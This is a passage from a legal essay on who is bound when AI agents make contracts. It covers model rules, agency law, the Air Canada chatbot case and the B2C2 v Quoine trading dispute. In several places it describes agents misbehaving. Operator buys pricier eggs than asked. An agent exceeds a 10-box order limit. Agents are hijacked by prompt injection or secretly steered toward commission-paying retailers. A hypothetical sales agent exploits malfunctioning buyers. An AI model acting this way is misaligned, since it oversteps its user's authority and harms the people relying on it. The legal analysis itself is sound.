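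Two of the rules are relevant to Fowler's egg purchase. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that article 6 requires the supplier of an assistant to keep the consumer in control. The supplier can include a step for the consumer to confirm or object to a purchase, or let the consumer opt out entirely. Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer when an assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought expensive ones, so he would have a good case that the purchase does not bind him.

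His position under the United Nations text is less certain. He could argue that he used Operator to search, so he was not using it "for that purpose" when it bought something. A court might accept this, or it might treat the purchase as an unexpected outcome, which is not enough to defeat attribution. In that case, Article 8 would hardly help him, because Instacart saw a normal order from a logged-in customer and had no reason to suspect anything.

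A shop that did nothing wrong may bear the cost of protecting the consumer. Sophia Tang, a law professor who commented on the rules at the institute's webinar, worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also doubted that the rules treat assistants as tools, as the institute intended, because some provisions make them look like agents. A limit on attribution does resemble the old rule that a human representative binds his principal only within his authority.

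### Terms for businesses

UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute are now drafting contract terms that companies could use without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May, which the institute's governing bodies had not yet approved. The project is due to end in March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*).

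Under the draft term on attribution, each company bears the legal effects of what its own approved system does. The parties then choose among four ways of handling an unexpected outcome. They can also choose what "unexpected" means. One definition covers anything that deviates from the limits the user set, and the order for 1,000 boxes would qualify if the manager had set the limit at 10. The four choices would then work as follows:

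- The office is not bound by the order.
- The office can object promptly if it could not reasonably have expected the order. Both companies then review what happened, and they may agree to release it.
- The office can reject the order by giving prompt notice, or accept it by giving prompt notice.
- The office can reject the order by giving prompt notice, and it is bound if it fails to do so.

The first choice is much better for the office than article 8, because the supplier bears the loss even if it could not have noticed the mistake. The second gives the office little unless the supplier cooperates. The third could be unfair in a volatile market. If the price of paper rose to $80 a box before the office had to give notice, the office could keep the boxes and save $20,000, but if the price fell, it could reject them. A supplier that understood this would presumably insist on a very short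 deadline.

These terms bind only the companies that sign them, and they cannot validate a contract that is invalid under the applicable law. They suit businesses with a continuing relationship or a shared platform. An office making its first purchase from a website will usually find only the supplier's own terms.

### What the European Union is considering

The European Union has not yet chosen between the two approaches. *The Role of Soft Law in Digital Regulation* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2025) lists a pilot project on "novel forms of contracting" among the Union's initiatives. Automated contracts have also come up in consultations on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. The Portuguese consumer association DECO (2025) wants specific rules for them, including explicit consent, because consumers are often unaware that they have made a contract. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE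 (2025) replies that existing consumer and data protection law already guarantees transparency and human oversight where companies use automation.

DECO is mostly concerned with companies that use chatbots to sell to people. Consumers who use their own AI agents raise a different problem, and explicit consent would help them only if they had to approve each purchase. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who spoke at the institute's webinar, praised its rules for contributing to legal certainty but warned that some may go too far and discourage innovation.

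### Attribution without status

No state appears to have enacted the 2024 text. UNCITRAL's table of enactments, dated 13 April 2026, does not yet list the text among its model laws (UNCITRAL, 2026). Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also expect legislation to take time, which is one reason they are drafting contract terms. For now, the text is better evidence of what governments could agree on than of what courts will do.

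Those governments knew about AI systems and compared several attribution rules before settling on attribution to the user. The 2024 text therefore addresses attribution for AI deliberately, unlike UETA, which does so incidentally for the American states. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's earlier texts did not adequately address the autonomy of AI and that the new one is meant to fill the gap.

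In the guide, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". It avoided "autonomous", and preferred "action" to "decision", so as not to imply that a system has a will of its own. UNCITRAL had already warned, in the guide to its 1996 model law, against reading that law as giving rights and obligations to a computer. Delegates in the 2022 discussions started from the same position. They emphasised that a system's output should always belong to a person, and one view was that machines lack the capacity to contract.

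But none of the 2024 articles denies legal personality to an AI system; only the guide does. A legislature that enacts the articles will therefore adopt the rule on attribution but not the statement about personality. UNCITRAL assumed that AI systems lack legal personality without making that a rule. This is a sensible way to get dozens of governments to agree on a trade law, and most contract disputes don't require anything more. The text gives AI systems a broad de facto capacity to make, change and end contracts for other people, but no capacity to hold rights or owe duties themselves.

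*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes going further by requiring AI agents to be registered and linked to a recognised legal person before they do anything of economic importance. This would add little for the paper order, since the office is easy to find. It would matter more if the office closed and its AI agent kept ordering paper from an account nobody had cancelled. Article 7 assigns an order to the person who uses the system, and by then there might be no such person.

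## Is an AI agent an agent under the law of agency?

Where UETA and the E-SIGN Act leave attribution open, an American court turns to the state's general law. The obvious place to look is the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. An AI agent is not currently a common-law agent, even though it shares the name and buys paper for an office much as a human buyer would. Judges can still borrow single rules from agency law, and some of those rules would change who pays for the 1,000 boxes.

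The standard summary of this law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. American courts rely on it heavily, although it is not a statute.

### Two persons who agree

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency in section 1.01 as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal must show agreement that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree too. The relationship is "fiduciary", meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty. Every element of this definition is hard to apply to an AI agent.

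A person here means any legal person, including a company or a government body. Agency law has few other requirements for an agent. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, the Duke law professor Deborah DeMott points out that a minor can act for an adult in a deal that the minor could not make for herself. The office could send a 15-year-old to buy its paper, and would have to pay for whatever she ordered within her instructions. It could not, however, appoint a program as its agent. In a comment on section 1.04, the Institute classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, who was the Restatement's sole reporter, or chief drafter, groups them with typewriters, calculators and fax machines.

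The Institute's comment describes programs this way only "at present". Relying on that phrase, Powell argues in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Institute had simple automated programs in mind, and that the law should now recognise autonomous systems as persons. But the same comment excludes animals, and its notes accept that a cat stalking a bird has purposes of its own. Cats and programs both lack the ability to hold rights and owe duties, and greater autonomy would not give it to them. A company has that ability because company law grants it, and under agency law the only question is whether some other law has done so.

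The requirement of agreement is also hard to meet. An AI agent may well reply "I'll order the paper now", but the definition requires someone who accepts a role and its duties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) concludes that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human being. Kerr's view that the program's consent is unnecessary may justify borrowing from agency law, but it does not bring the program within the definition.

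Control means a right to direct the agent's work. DeMott illustrates it with *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a website operator published an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. She sued both the operator and the site's commercial sponsor, which had given him $8,000. The sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions because it had no right to decide what he published. The user of an AI agent has more control than the sponsor had, but shares it with the developer. OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models, which Desai and Riedl discuss, ranks the platform's instructions above those of developers who build on it, and both above the user's. A human agent, by contrast, must obey all of the principal's lawful instructions.

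An agent's duty of loyalty forbids taking secret commissions, working for the other side and using the principal's property for personal gain. The principal can sue an agent who breaches it. A developer can design a program to behave loyally, but if it does not, the user has no claim against the program, which has no money and cannot appear in court.

### Ten boxes or a thousand

If a court applied agency law to the paper order anyway, the result would depend mostly on authority. A common-law agent has *actual authority* for an act if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants her to do it. This includes acts that the principal didn't mention but the task reasonably implies. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an assistant told to send a document overnight for at most $100. She may choose the courier, but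 if she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

If a manager tells a human buyer to order 10 boxes, the buyer has no actual authority to order 1,000. The test for actual authority is awkward to apply to an AI agent because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could instead ask what a sensible human buyer would have understood from the same instruction, and it would still find authority to order only 10 boxes.

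The supplier would therefore rely on *apparent authority*, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The agent's own claims about her authority do not count. Two cases that DeMott describes show how far the rule extends.

In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), Albert Arillotta bought old railcars from CSX by email and telephone and paid with a cheque for about $115,757 that bounced. He did not work for Recovery Express, but the company had given him an email address at its domain. CSX sued the company and lost. The judge reasoned that if an email address were enough to show authority to act for a company, a night watchman could commit it to the same contracts as its president.

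In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that would show how faithful its recordings were. The company had privately told him to promise payment only out of each recital's takings. He promised the singers unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business, and the company had to pay them.

The supplier would cite *Kidd*, because it could not see the 10-box limit in the prompt, just as the singers could not see the agent's private instructions. The office would cite *CSX* and argue that a login shows only some connection with the customer. A login with a saved payment card is stronger evidence than an email address, so the supplier would probably win if the order were of ordinary size. It might lose if a four-person office ordered 1,000 boxes, because its belief that the order was authorized has to be reasonable.

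An employer is generally not liable for harm that an employee causes on a "frolic", a departure from work for the employee's own purposes. In DeMott's view, a malfunctioning program is not comparable to that employee. The user is responsible for it as for any other faulty machine, even if nobody anticipated the fault. Treating the AI agent as a common-law agent could therefore be better for the office than treating it as a tool.

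| | Human buyer | AI agent treated as a common-law agent | AI agent treated as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier reasonably believed the order was authorised | The office pays, and can claim from the buyer | The office pays, and has no claim against the program | The office pays |
| The supplier should have had doubts | The office does not pay, and the supplier may claim from the buyer | The office does not pay, and the supplier has no claim against the program | Ordinary contract law decides, and may release the office |

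Unlike a human buyer, an AI agent cannot be held liable for breaking its instructions. The business that loses the dispute over the agent's authority therefore bears the financial loss, unless it has a claim against the developer.

### What the computer knew

Agency law also generally treats what an agent learns in the course of the relationship as known to the principal, a rule called *imputation* (Loewenstein 2013, *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*). The rule does not apply when the agent learns something while acting entirely against the principal, such as an employee who is defrauding the firm.

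Suppose a supplier's website carries a notice that one of its papers jams the office's model of printer. If a human buyer read the notice and ordered the paper anyway, the office could hardly complain later that nobody had warned it. If imputation applied to software, the same would be true when an AI agent processed the page. But the exception for agents who act against their principal's interests would be hard to apply. Prompt injection might cause an AI agent to act against its user's interests, and a judge would then have to decide whether a hijacked program resembles a dishonest employee.

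DeMott took up imputation again in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. The contract law scholar Eliza Mik reviews it in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) and reports DeMott's view that imputation could simplify lawsuits over opaque systems, because a company could not plead ignorance of what its program had processed. But the company might also have to answer for everything the program inferred or could have inferred. Mik is wary, because the doctrine was made for knowledge in human brains and it is hard to extract what a neural network "knows". Her objection is strongest for facts a model absorbed in training. It is much easier to prove whether the agent opened the page with the printer notice, because a log of its browsing would record the visit.

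A court can often avoid the problem by looking at what the people in the company knew. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit did this in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a case about a much simpler machine than an AI agent. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to renew the policy and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent sent the cheque on without mentioning the accident, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

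State Farm argued that it had not knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, because an unimaginative machine had renewed the policy. The court ruled against the company and wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The claims adjuster and his superintendent had both known of the accident before the renewal notice went out, and the court attributed their knowledge to the company. State Farm also waited more than five weeks after sending the notice before it told Bockhorst that he had no cover for the accident.

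That sentence fitted the facts of 1969 because the judges could identify a human error, the local agent's failure to pass on what he knew. It fits the paper order less well, since the manager typed 10 and no employee of the office made a mistake. A court could still hold the office to the order because it chose to buy through a machine, but that principle is broader than the one the judges needed in *Bockhorst*.

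### The airline's chatbot

The best-known recent case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot that gave wrong advice. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the date of the ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction, but did not receive it.

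The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the likely reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a theory Desai and Riedl attribute to the airline itself. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as just another part of the website. Agency law would not have helped the airline either, since an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Air Canada would have owed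 Moffatt the same money if a human employee had carelessly given the same advice.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Within days, the law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level ruling that analysed the problem only superficially. But it illustrates well a disagreement between DeMott and Mik.

DeMott's 2026 article maintains her earlier position that an AI agent is a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys, and that it is "not the common law agent of either", however independently it works. She warns that borrowing pieces of agency law because of the shared word "agent" may detach legal terms from the rules that give them their meaning. But she thinks apparent authority could support liability when a company holds out a tool to the public as able to deal for it. A customer cannot see the tool's instructions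 or tell whether it is working properly, so the company should not escape liability by proving that the tool departed from those instructions.

Mik accepts most of this, but she doubts that apparent authority is needed, because if the AI agent is a tool, its user is already responsible for it. She also doubts that the doctrine fits, because it protects a customer who believes that one party is acting for another. Someone who chats with a shopping bot on Amazon probably thinks she is dealing with Amazon, just as the tribunal saw only an airline and its website. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the program works out of sight, or if the customer is another AI agent and no human holds such a belief.

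Mik seems right about a company that runs its own chatbot. DeMott's suggestion is more useful when customers trust one business but another uses the tool. If a hotel lets a booking platform run an assistant under the hotel's name, and the assistant promises a guest a free suite, the platform is the tool's user, but the guest relied on the hotel, which created that reliance by lending its name. Under apparent authority, the hotel would have to keep the promise. Even here, a judge could leave the program out of the analysis and treat the platform as the hotel's apparent agent, since the platform is a company.

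### The company behind the program

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises the possibility that the company providing an AI agent is the customer's common-law agent. This would solve the problem of personhood, because the company, unlike the software, can agree to act, owe loyalty and pay damages. The company might also escape liability for an unauthorised purchase if the customer later approved, or "ratified", it. For example, if an AI agent ordered 1,000 boxes without authority, and the office using it found them and began selling them to its neighbours, the office would probably have ratified the order.

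*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, comes closest to this idea. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants using Workday's software, and none hired him. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. American discrimination statutes apply to employers and their agents, and Workday replied that it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim that Workday was the employers' agent to proceed because, by Mobley's account, employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring tasks of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's own criteria by rote. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

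Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, or whether Mobley's description of Workday's role was true. The word "agent" came from the discrimination statutes, so the case does not settle who is an agent in a contract dispute. The judge did not need to treat the software as anybody's agent, because she asked what job the employers had delegated and to which company.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, reaches a similar conclusion using an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's agent. The program cannot even be LitAI's subagent, a helper who also owes duties to the author, because it has no assets and LitAI's instructions override the author's. LitAI should therefore take full responsibility for what the program does. It is doubtful that it would in practice, since, according to the paper, providers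 use their terms of service to cap their liability and keep customers out of court.

A common-law agent also works under the principal's control, and an ordinary developer that sells the same assistant to millions of customers does not obviously work under the control of any of them. It could argue that it sold the office a tool and never agreed to buy any paper. That argument is weaker for a service that offers to handle a company's purchasing from start to finish.

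### Shadow principals

Loyalty is the hardest part of agency law to reproduce with software, because the user is not the only one giving instructions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses settings hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers that exert such hidden influence.

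In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, the law professor Christina Lee (2025) builds a legal argument about developers around the concept of a shadow principal. Developers' influence on an AI agent is persistent and extensive but incomplete, and it continues while the agent is supposedly acting for the user. Lee argues that agency law's existing tools are inadequate for this, and that lawyers should adapt them rather than abandon them.

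Agency law has rules for hidden principals and for agents who act for two principals. The rules on an *undisclosed principal* protect a supplier who does not know that the buyer is acting for someone else, whereas with a shadow principal the uninformed party is the user. A person who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each of them about the other, disclose whatever would reasonably affect their judgment, and deal fairly with both. That rule would suit a shopping agent with a secret commission quite well, but it puts the duty to disclose on the agent, and a program cannot owe a duty. If the developer counted as the user's agent, the developer would owe it. A sentence about "commercial partners" deep in the terms of service might then not be enough to secure the user's consent, because the Restatement requires good faith and disclosure of all material facts before a principal's consent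 counts.

Desai and Riedl instead treat agency law as a specification for engineers. They think applying it directly to software would fail because its penalties work on people who fear losing money. Software can be governed in other ways. Programs usually deal with each other through an API, an interface where the receiving side decides which requests to accept. A human buyer can ignore a spending limit, but a supplier's API could refuse orders above a set amount unless the customer confirms them. An AI agent could not place a larger order through that API without the confirmation.

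Desai and Riedl's main complaint is that developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but not loyal. Suppose a user asks for a record player under $450, and the agent buys one for $350 although another shop has the identical model for $300. The agent was helpful and stayed within budget. But if it chose the more expensive shop because the developer earns a commission there, a human agent who did the same would have broken the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to add loyalty as an aim, along with telling outsiders that they are dealing with an AI agent. American agency law does not require that disclosure, but Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over shopping agents on its site suggests that some shops care about it.

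*Agents Aren't Agents* warns that undivided loyalty would turn an AI agent into a "henchman" that carries out harmful or illegal orders. Agency law partly addresses this worry, because a human agent has to obey only lawful instructions. A loyal shopping agent could still refuse to buy stolen goods. The harder conflicts concern lawful requests that a developer dislikes, such as asking a shop's own assistant for a competitor's prices. Desai and Riedl think this assistant is in substance working for the shop, and customers probably expect that. They are less likely to expect it from an assistant they pay for themselves. To check whose interests an assistant serves, a user would have to monitor it, a problem that Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also approaches through agency law and economics.

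### A power or a bill?

When a judge borrows a single rule from agency law, software can appear to gain a new legal capacity. The Restatement defines apparent authority as a "power held by an agent or other actor" to affect the principal's legal relations with outsiders, which is a power in Hohfeld's sense. If a judge applied that definition literally to the office's AI agent, the judge would be accepting that a program can hold such a power. The judge could order the office to pay the same bill without accepting this, by calling the program a tool.

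The courts have so far taken the second course. In *Bockhorst* the judges traced the renewal to human errors, and in *Moffatt* the tribunal treated the chatbot as just part of a website. Yet State Farm's computer gave Bockhorst insurance cover that no employee had decided to give him, so it had a de facto capacity to change State Farm's legal position.

Courts are unlikely to extend much more of agency law to software than the rules on authority and imputed knowledge. Those rules concern the principal and the outsider, and they can work even if the agent owns nothing, as the Roman law on slaves' dealings did. The rest of agency law concerns the principal and the agent. For example, an agent who disobeys must compensate the principal, and an agent who spends her own money on the principal's business can claim it back. These rules require an agent that can own property and owe money, so a court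 could not apply them to a program without first treating it as a legal person.

Desai and Riedl fear that describing software as independent will encourage companies to disclaim responsibility for it, and perhaps lead to personhood and liability shields. Even without personhood, a company could get some of that protection by arguing that its AI agent exceeded its authority. If the argument succeeded, the program would gain no rights, the company would pay nothing, and the outsider would bear the loss. A judge can prevent this by using apparent authority to hold companies to what their programs appear able to do, even if the companies had set limits that outsiders could not see.

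Some writers would leave such choices to the courts. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* favours updating agency law over time to cover AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing cases of harm more finely. Product law would apply when an AI agent is used purely as a tool, and a test borrowed from the law on independent contractors would apply when user and agent plan together. Case-by-case development suits a technology that changes quickly, but the resulting law depends heavily on which case comes first. If it concerns a pensioner whose shopping agent emptied her account, a sympathetic judge might accept that the agent exceeded its authority, and large companies would later cite the ruling.

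## Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

Contract law sometimes releases a party that made a mistake, but usually only if the other party knew about it. When programs make the contract, there may be nobody who knew anything at the time. Singapore's courts faced this problem in a dispute between the companies Quoine and B2C2 over cryptocurrency trades that their programs made on 19 April 2017. The courts considered what the programmer had known. This test works for software that follows rules a person wrote, but it is much harder to apply to a trained AI model.

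### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran an online exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also by far the largest "market maker" on its own exchange, a trader that constantly offers to buy and to sell and profits from the gap between the two prices. A program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. B2C2, an English company, was a smaller market maker there. One of its founders, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software.

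According to the trial judgment in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019), Quoine changed the passwords on several systems on 13 April and forgot to make the matching changes to its pricing program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody at Quoine noticed, because the alert for such failures was switched off. Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining orders.

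Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. Late on 19 April, a shortage of orders led the exchange's software to calculate that their collateral no longer covered their loans. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available to repay the loans. The offers at about 0.04 bitcoin per ether ran out first, and the price climbed to 1 bitcoin. At 11.52 p.m. the cheapest offers left were B2C2's, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin.

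Boonen had chosen that price ten months earlier. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the best 20 orders on the exchange. In an empty market it would have stopped, so Boonen gave it a fallback price. He first set this close to infinity, later lowered it to about 50 bitcoin, and finally chose 10, partly so that the exchange would not reject the order. He testified that the price had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

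*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017), an earlier ruling in the case by the Singapore International Commercial Court, records an ordinary sale from the same evening. At 11.29 p.m., B2C2 sold 46.8384 ether at 0.03969496 bitcoin each, for a total of about 1.86 bitcoin. At the fallback price of 10, the same ether would have sold for about 468 bitcoin, or roughly 250 times as much. In the disputed trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin, when the usual rate would have given it about 12. Pulsar's account held only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange deducted more than 3,000 because its software did not check the balance.

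At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 sent Quoine an email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's terms, under which a filled order was "irreversible". Four weeks before the trades, Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice had never become part of the contract. Quoine therefore needed another justification for cancelling the trades, and its main argument was mistake.

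### Why the other side has to know

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which applies when only one side is mistaken. The mistaken side is normally still bound. Courts judge an agreement by how it looks from the outside, because nobody could rely on an order if the buyer could later escape by revealing a private misunderstanding. But someone who knows the other party is mistaken isn't relying on appearances, and has no good reason to hold that party to the deal.

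In Singapore's leading case, an online shop advertised a laser printer for 66 dollars instead of 3,854. Before the shop noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Several buyers who had together ordered hundreds sued for delivery and lost, because they had known the price was wrong.

Singapore has two versions of the doctrine:

- At common law, one party must be mistaken about a fundamental term, and the other must actually know it. Shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as knowing. The contract is then void, as if it had never existed.
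- In equity, a more flexible body of rules, it is enough that the other party ought to have known, provided that it also behaved unconscionably. A court may then set the contract aside, but it can refuse, for instance to protect an innocent third party.

Neither version was written with programs in mind. Neither the buyers, Pulsar and Tomita, nor the seller, Boonen, knew they were trading. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, commenting on the trial judgment, pointed out that if the doctrine required knowledge at the moment of contracting, any company could avoid it by automating its trades.

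### The programmer's state of mind

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender. If it matters what a blender was meant to do, a court can ask the cook who filled it and switched it on. Trading software runs unsupervised, so he looked to the programmer, as the person who had made it work as it did.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge. They readily found that the programs had made contracts, even though neither side knew of the contracts or their terms in advance. In a 2007 English case, software had issued insurance policies that bound the insurers in much the same way. On mistake, the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

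Low and Mik had objected that a programmer cannot foresee a particular mistake. The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. They also counted knowledge gained after the program was written, up to the moment of the contract, and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. If Boonen had heard about the breakdown on 18 April and left his software on in order to profit, B2C2 would probably have lost.

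But there was no evidence that Boonen had heard anything. The trial judge accepted that he thought a sale at 10 bitcoin unlikely and had not considered in any detail what might cause one. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in a volatile market. The Singapore International Commercial Court called this opportunistic but not sinister, and the appeal judges saw no reason to disagree. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but did not get the bitcoin. The price had risen so much by 2019 that the trial judge thought ordering Quoine to hand it over would be too harsh. The amount of damages was left to be decided later.

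Quoine had wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face, in which case nobody would have agreed to pay 10 bitcoin. The majority found this artificial because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. This is a fair answer to professional traders, especially as other exchanges' terms let them cancel obviously wrong trades. Quoine could have had such a term too if it had told its customers properly.

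The Singapore Court of Appeal may not have needed the rule about programmers. It thought that Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but were not mistaken about a term of the contract. Both programs had worked as designed. The judges relied on an English case of 1871 about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing that they were old. Such a buyer must take the oats, even if the seller realises what he believes, unless their age was part of the deal. The majority said that this might be enough to dispose of the common-law argument, which gives a later court some room to confine the rest of the reasoning.

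The majority also knew that they were adapting old law to a new use. They described their task as making incremental adjustments, and said that any fundamental redesign might be better left to the legislature. No one had asked them whether programs should have legal capacities, but their decision confirmed that a program could earn its owner a claim to 3,092 bitcoin through trades made while the people involved were asleep.

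### "Outworkers, not overlords"

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, formerly of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the common-law doctrine of mistake did not apply, but thought that equity should adapt. His test was what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, and B2C2's own email showed what that was. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

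His main criticism was that the majority's question leaves out the best evidence of a mistake. A human trader who is offered 250 times the usual price will look for news that might explain it and, finding none, will conclude that something has broken. Boonen could not do this in 2016 for a trade in 2017. He could honestly believe that an extraordinary event might one day justify a price of 10 bitcoin, and under the majority's rule that belief protected B2C2 even though no such event had happened.

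Lord Mance also did not think that Quoine's carelessness should decide the case. The same question would have come up if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the pricing program, and nobody would have been at fault.

He gave weight to the fact that nobody had suggested cancellation would harm B2C2 or anyone else. Cancellation will not always be harmless. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although B2C2 did not rely on this. His test would also be harder to apply to smaller errors. Every trader can see that a price 250 times too high is wrong, but they might disagree about one that is twice the usual rate. A company whose software had made such a sale overnight could not be sure of keeping its profit.

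An English court might be unable to follow Lord Mance. The majority read the English cases as suggesting, on balance, that courts there have no equitable power to set aside a contract for unilateral mistake. In *Smart Legal Contracts* (2021), the Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends law reform, concluded that existing law could accommodate contracts written in or performed by code without a new statute, and that programs can reach agreements that bind the people who deploy them. It expected judges to develop the common law gradually where code raises new problems. Under that approach, an English judge who preferred Lord Mance's result would have to develop the law of mistake considerably.

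### When nobody chose the price

Both Singapore judgments are about "deterministic" programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Thorley expected the law to develop further, particularly for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

The majority's rule worked because Boonen had picked the number 10 and could explain why, so determinism is not quite the right dividing line. A simple program that picks a random price between $50 and $60 is not deterministic, but its programmer knows exactly what it might do. Training an AI model adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the model performs well, and no engineer decides what it will charge for a particular box of paper, even if a developer sets it to give the same answer every time.

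Suppose the paper supplier replaces its website with an AI sales agent. The engineers who trained the underlying model have never heard of the supplier, another company built the sales product, and the supplier's manager only typed an instruction to get the best price from each customer. The manager's knowledge is the most sensible to count, since the majority also counted the knowledge of the person running the program, but she may not know anything useful.

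Now suppose that, after thousands of sales, the agent starts charging $600 a box instead of $60 whenever a buyer's AI agent sends garbled messages, because malfunctioning agents tend to accept any price. A human salesman who did this would know that the buyer was mistaken, and the supplier could not enforce the sale. Here no person knew of the mistake, so under the majority's rule the sale would probably stand. If the manager noticed the pattern in the accounts and let it continue, her knowledge would count against the supplier, which gives the supplier a reason not to look closely. The rule on wilful blindness limits this, but only if she ignored something obvious.

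The order for 1,000 boxes has a similar problem, even if the supplier still uses a simple website. The website's programmer could not have known that an order of that size would be a mistake, because universities place such orders on purpose. The office would therefore lose under the majority's rule, however small its past orders were. Lord Mance's reasonable trader would take those past orders into account, much as a court could under article 8 of the 2024 United Nations model law.

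### Judging by conduct

One way around the problem is to stop looking for a state of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that liability in free speech, copyright and criminal law often depends on intent. Current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so these rules might let people who use AI escape liability. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose objective standards, which judge outward conduct.

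Ayres and Balkin focus mainly on harm, but their approach suits contracts well because contract law is already largely objective. For the $600 paper, a court would ask whether a reasonable seller charging that customer that price would have realised something was wrong. What the manager knew and how the model arrived at the price would not matter. The supplier might lose a sale without having been dishonest. That seems acceptable when it loses only a windfall, but the same standard would be much harsher in a criminal trial.

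Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take almost the opposite approach. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. That treatment would apply only under particular doctrines and would not make the system a legal person. A court could then find that the sales agent had exploited malfunctioning buyers and hold that against the supplier, much as agency law imputes an employee's knowledge to the employer. But although the price and the customer's history would usually be enough, the parties would have to argue about what the model was pursuing, probably with expert witnesses, and few disputes about paper are worth that expense.

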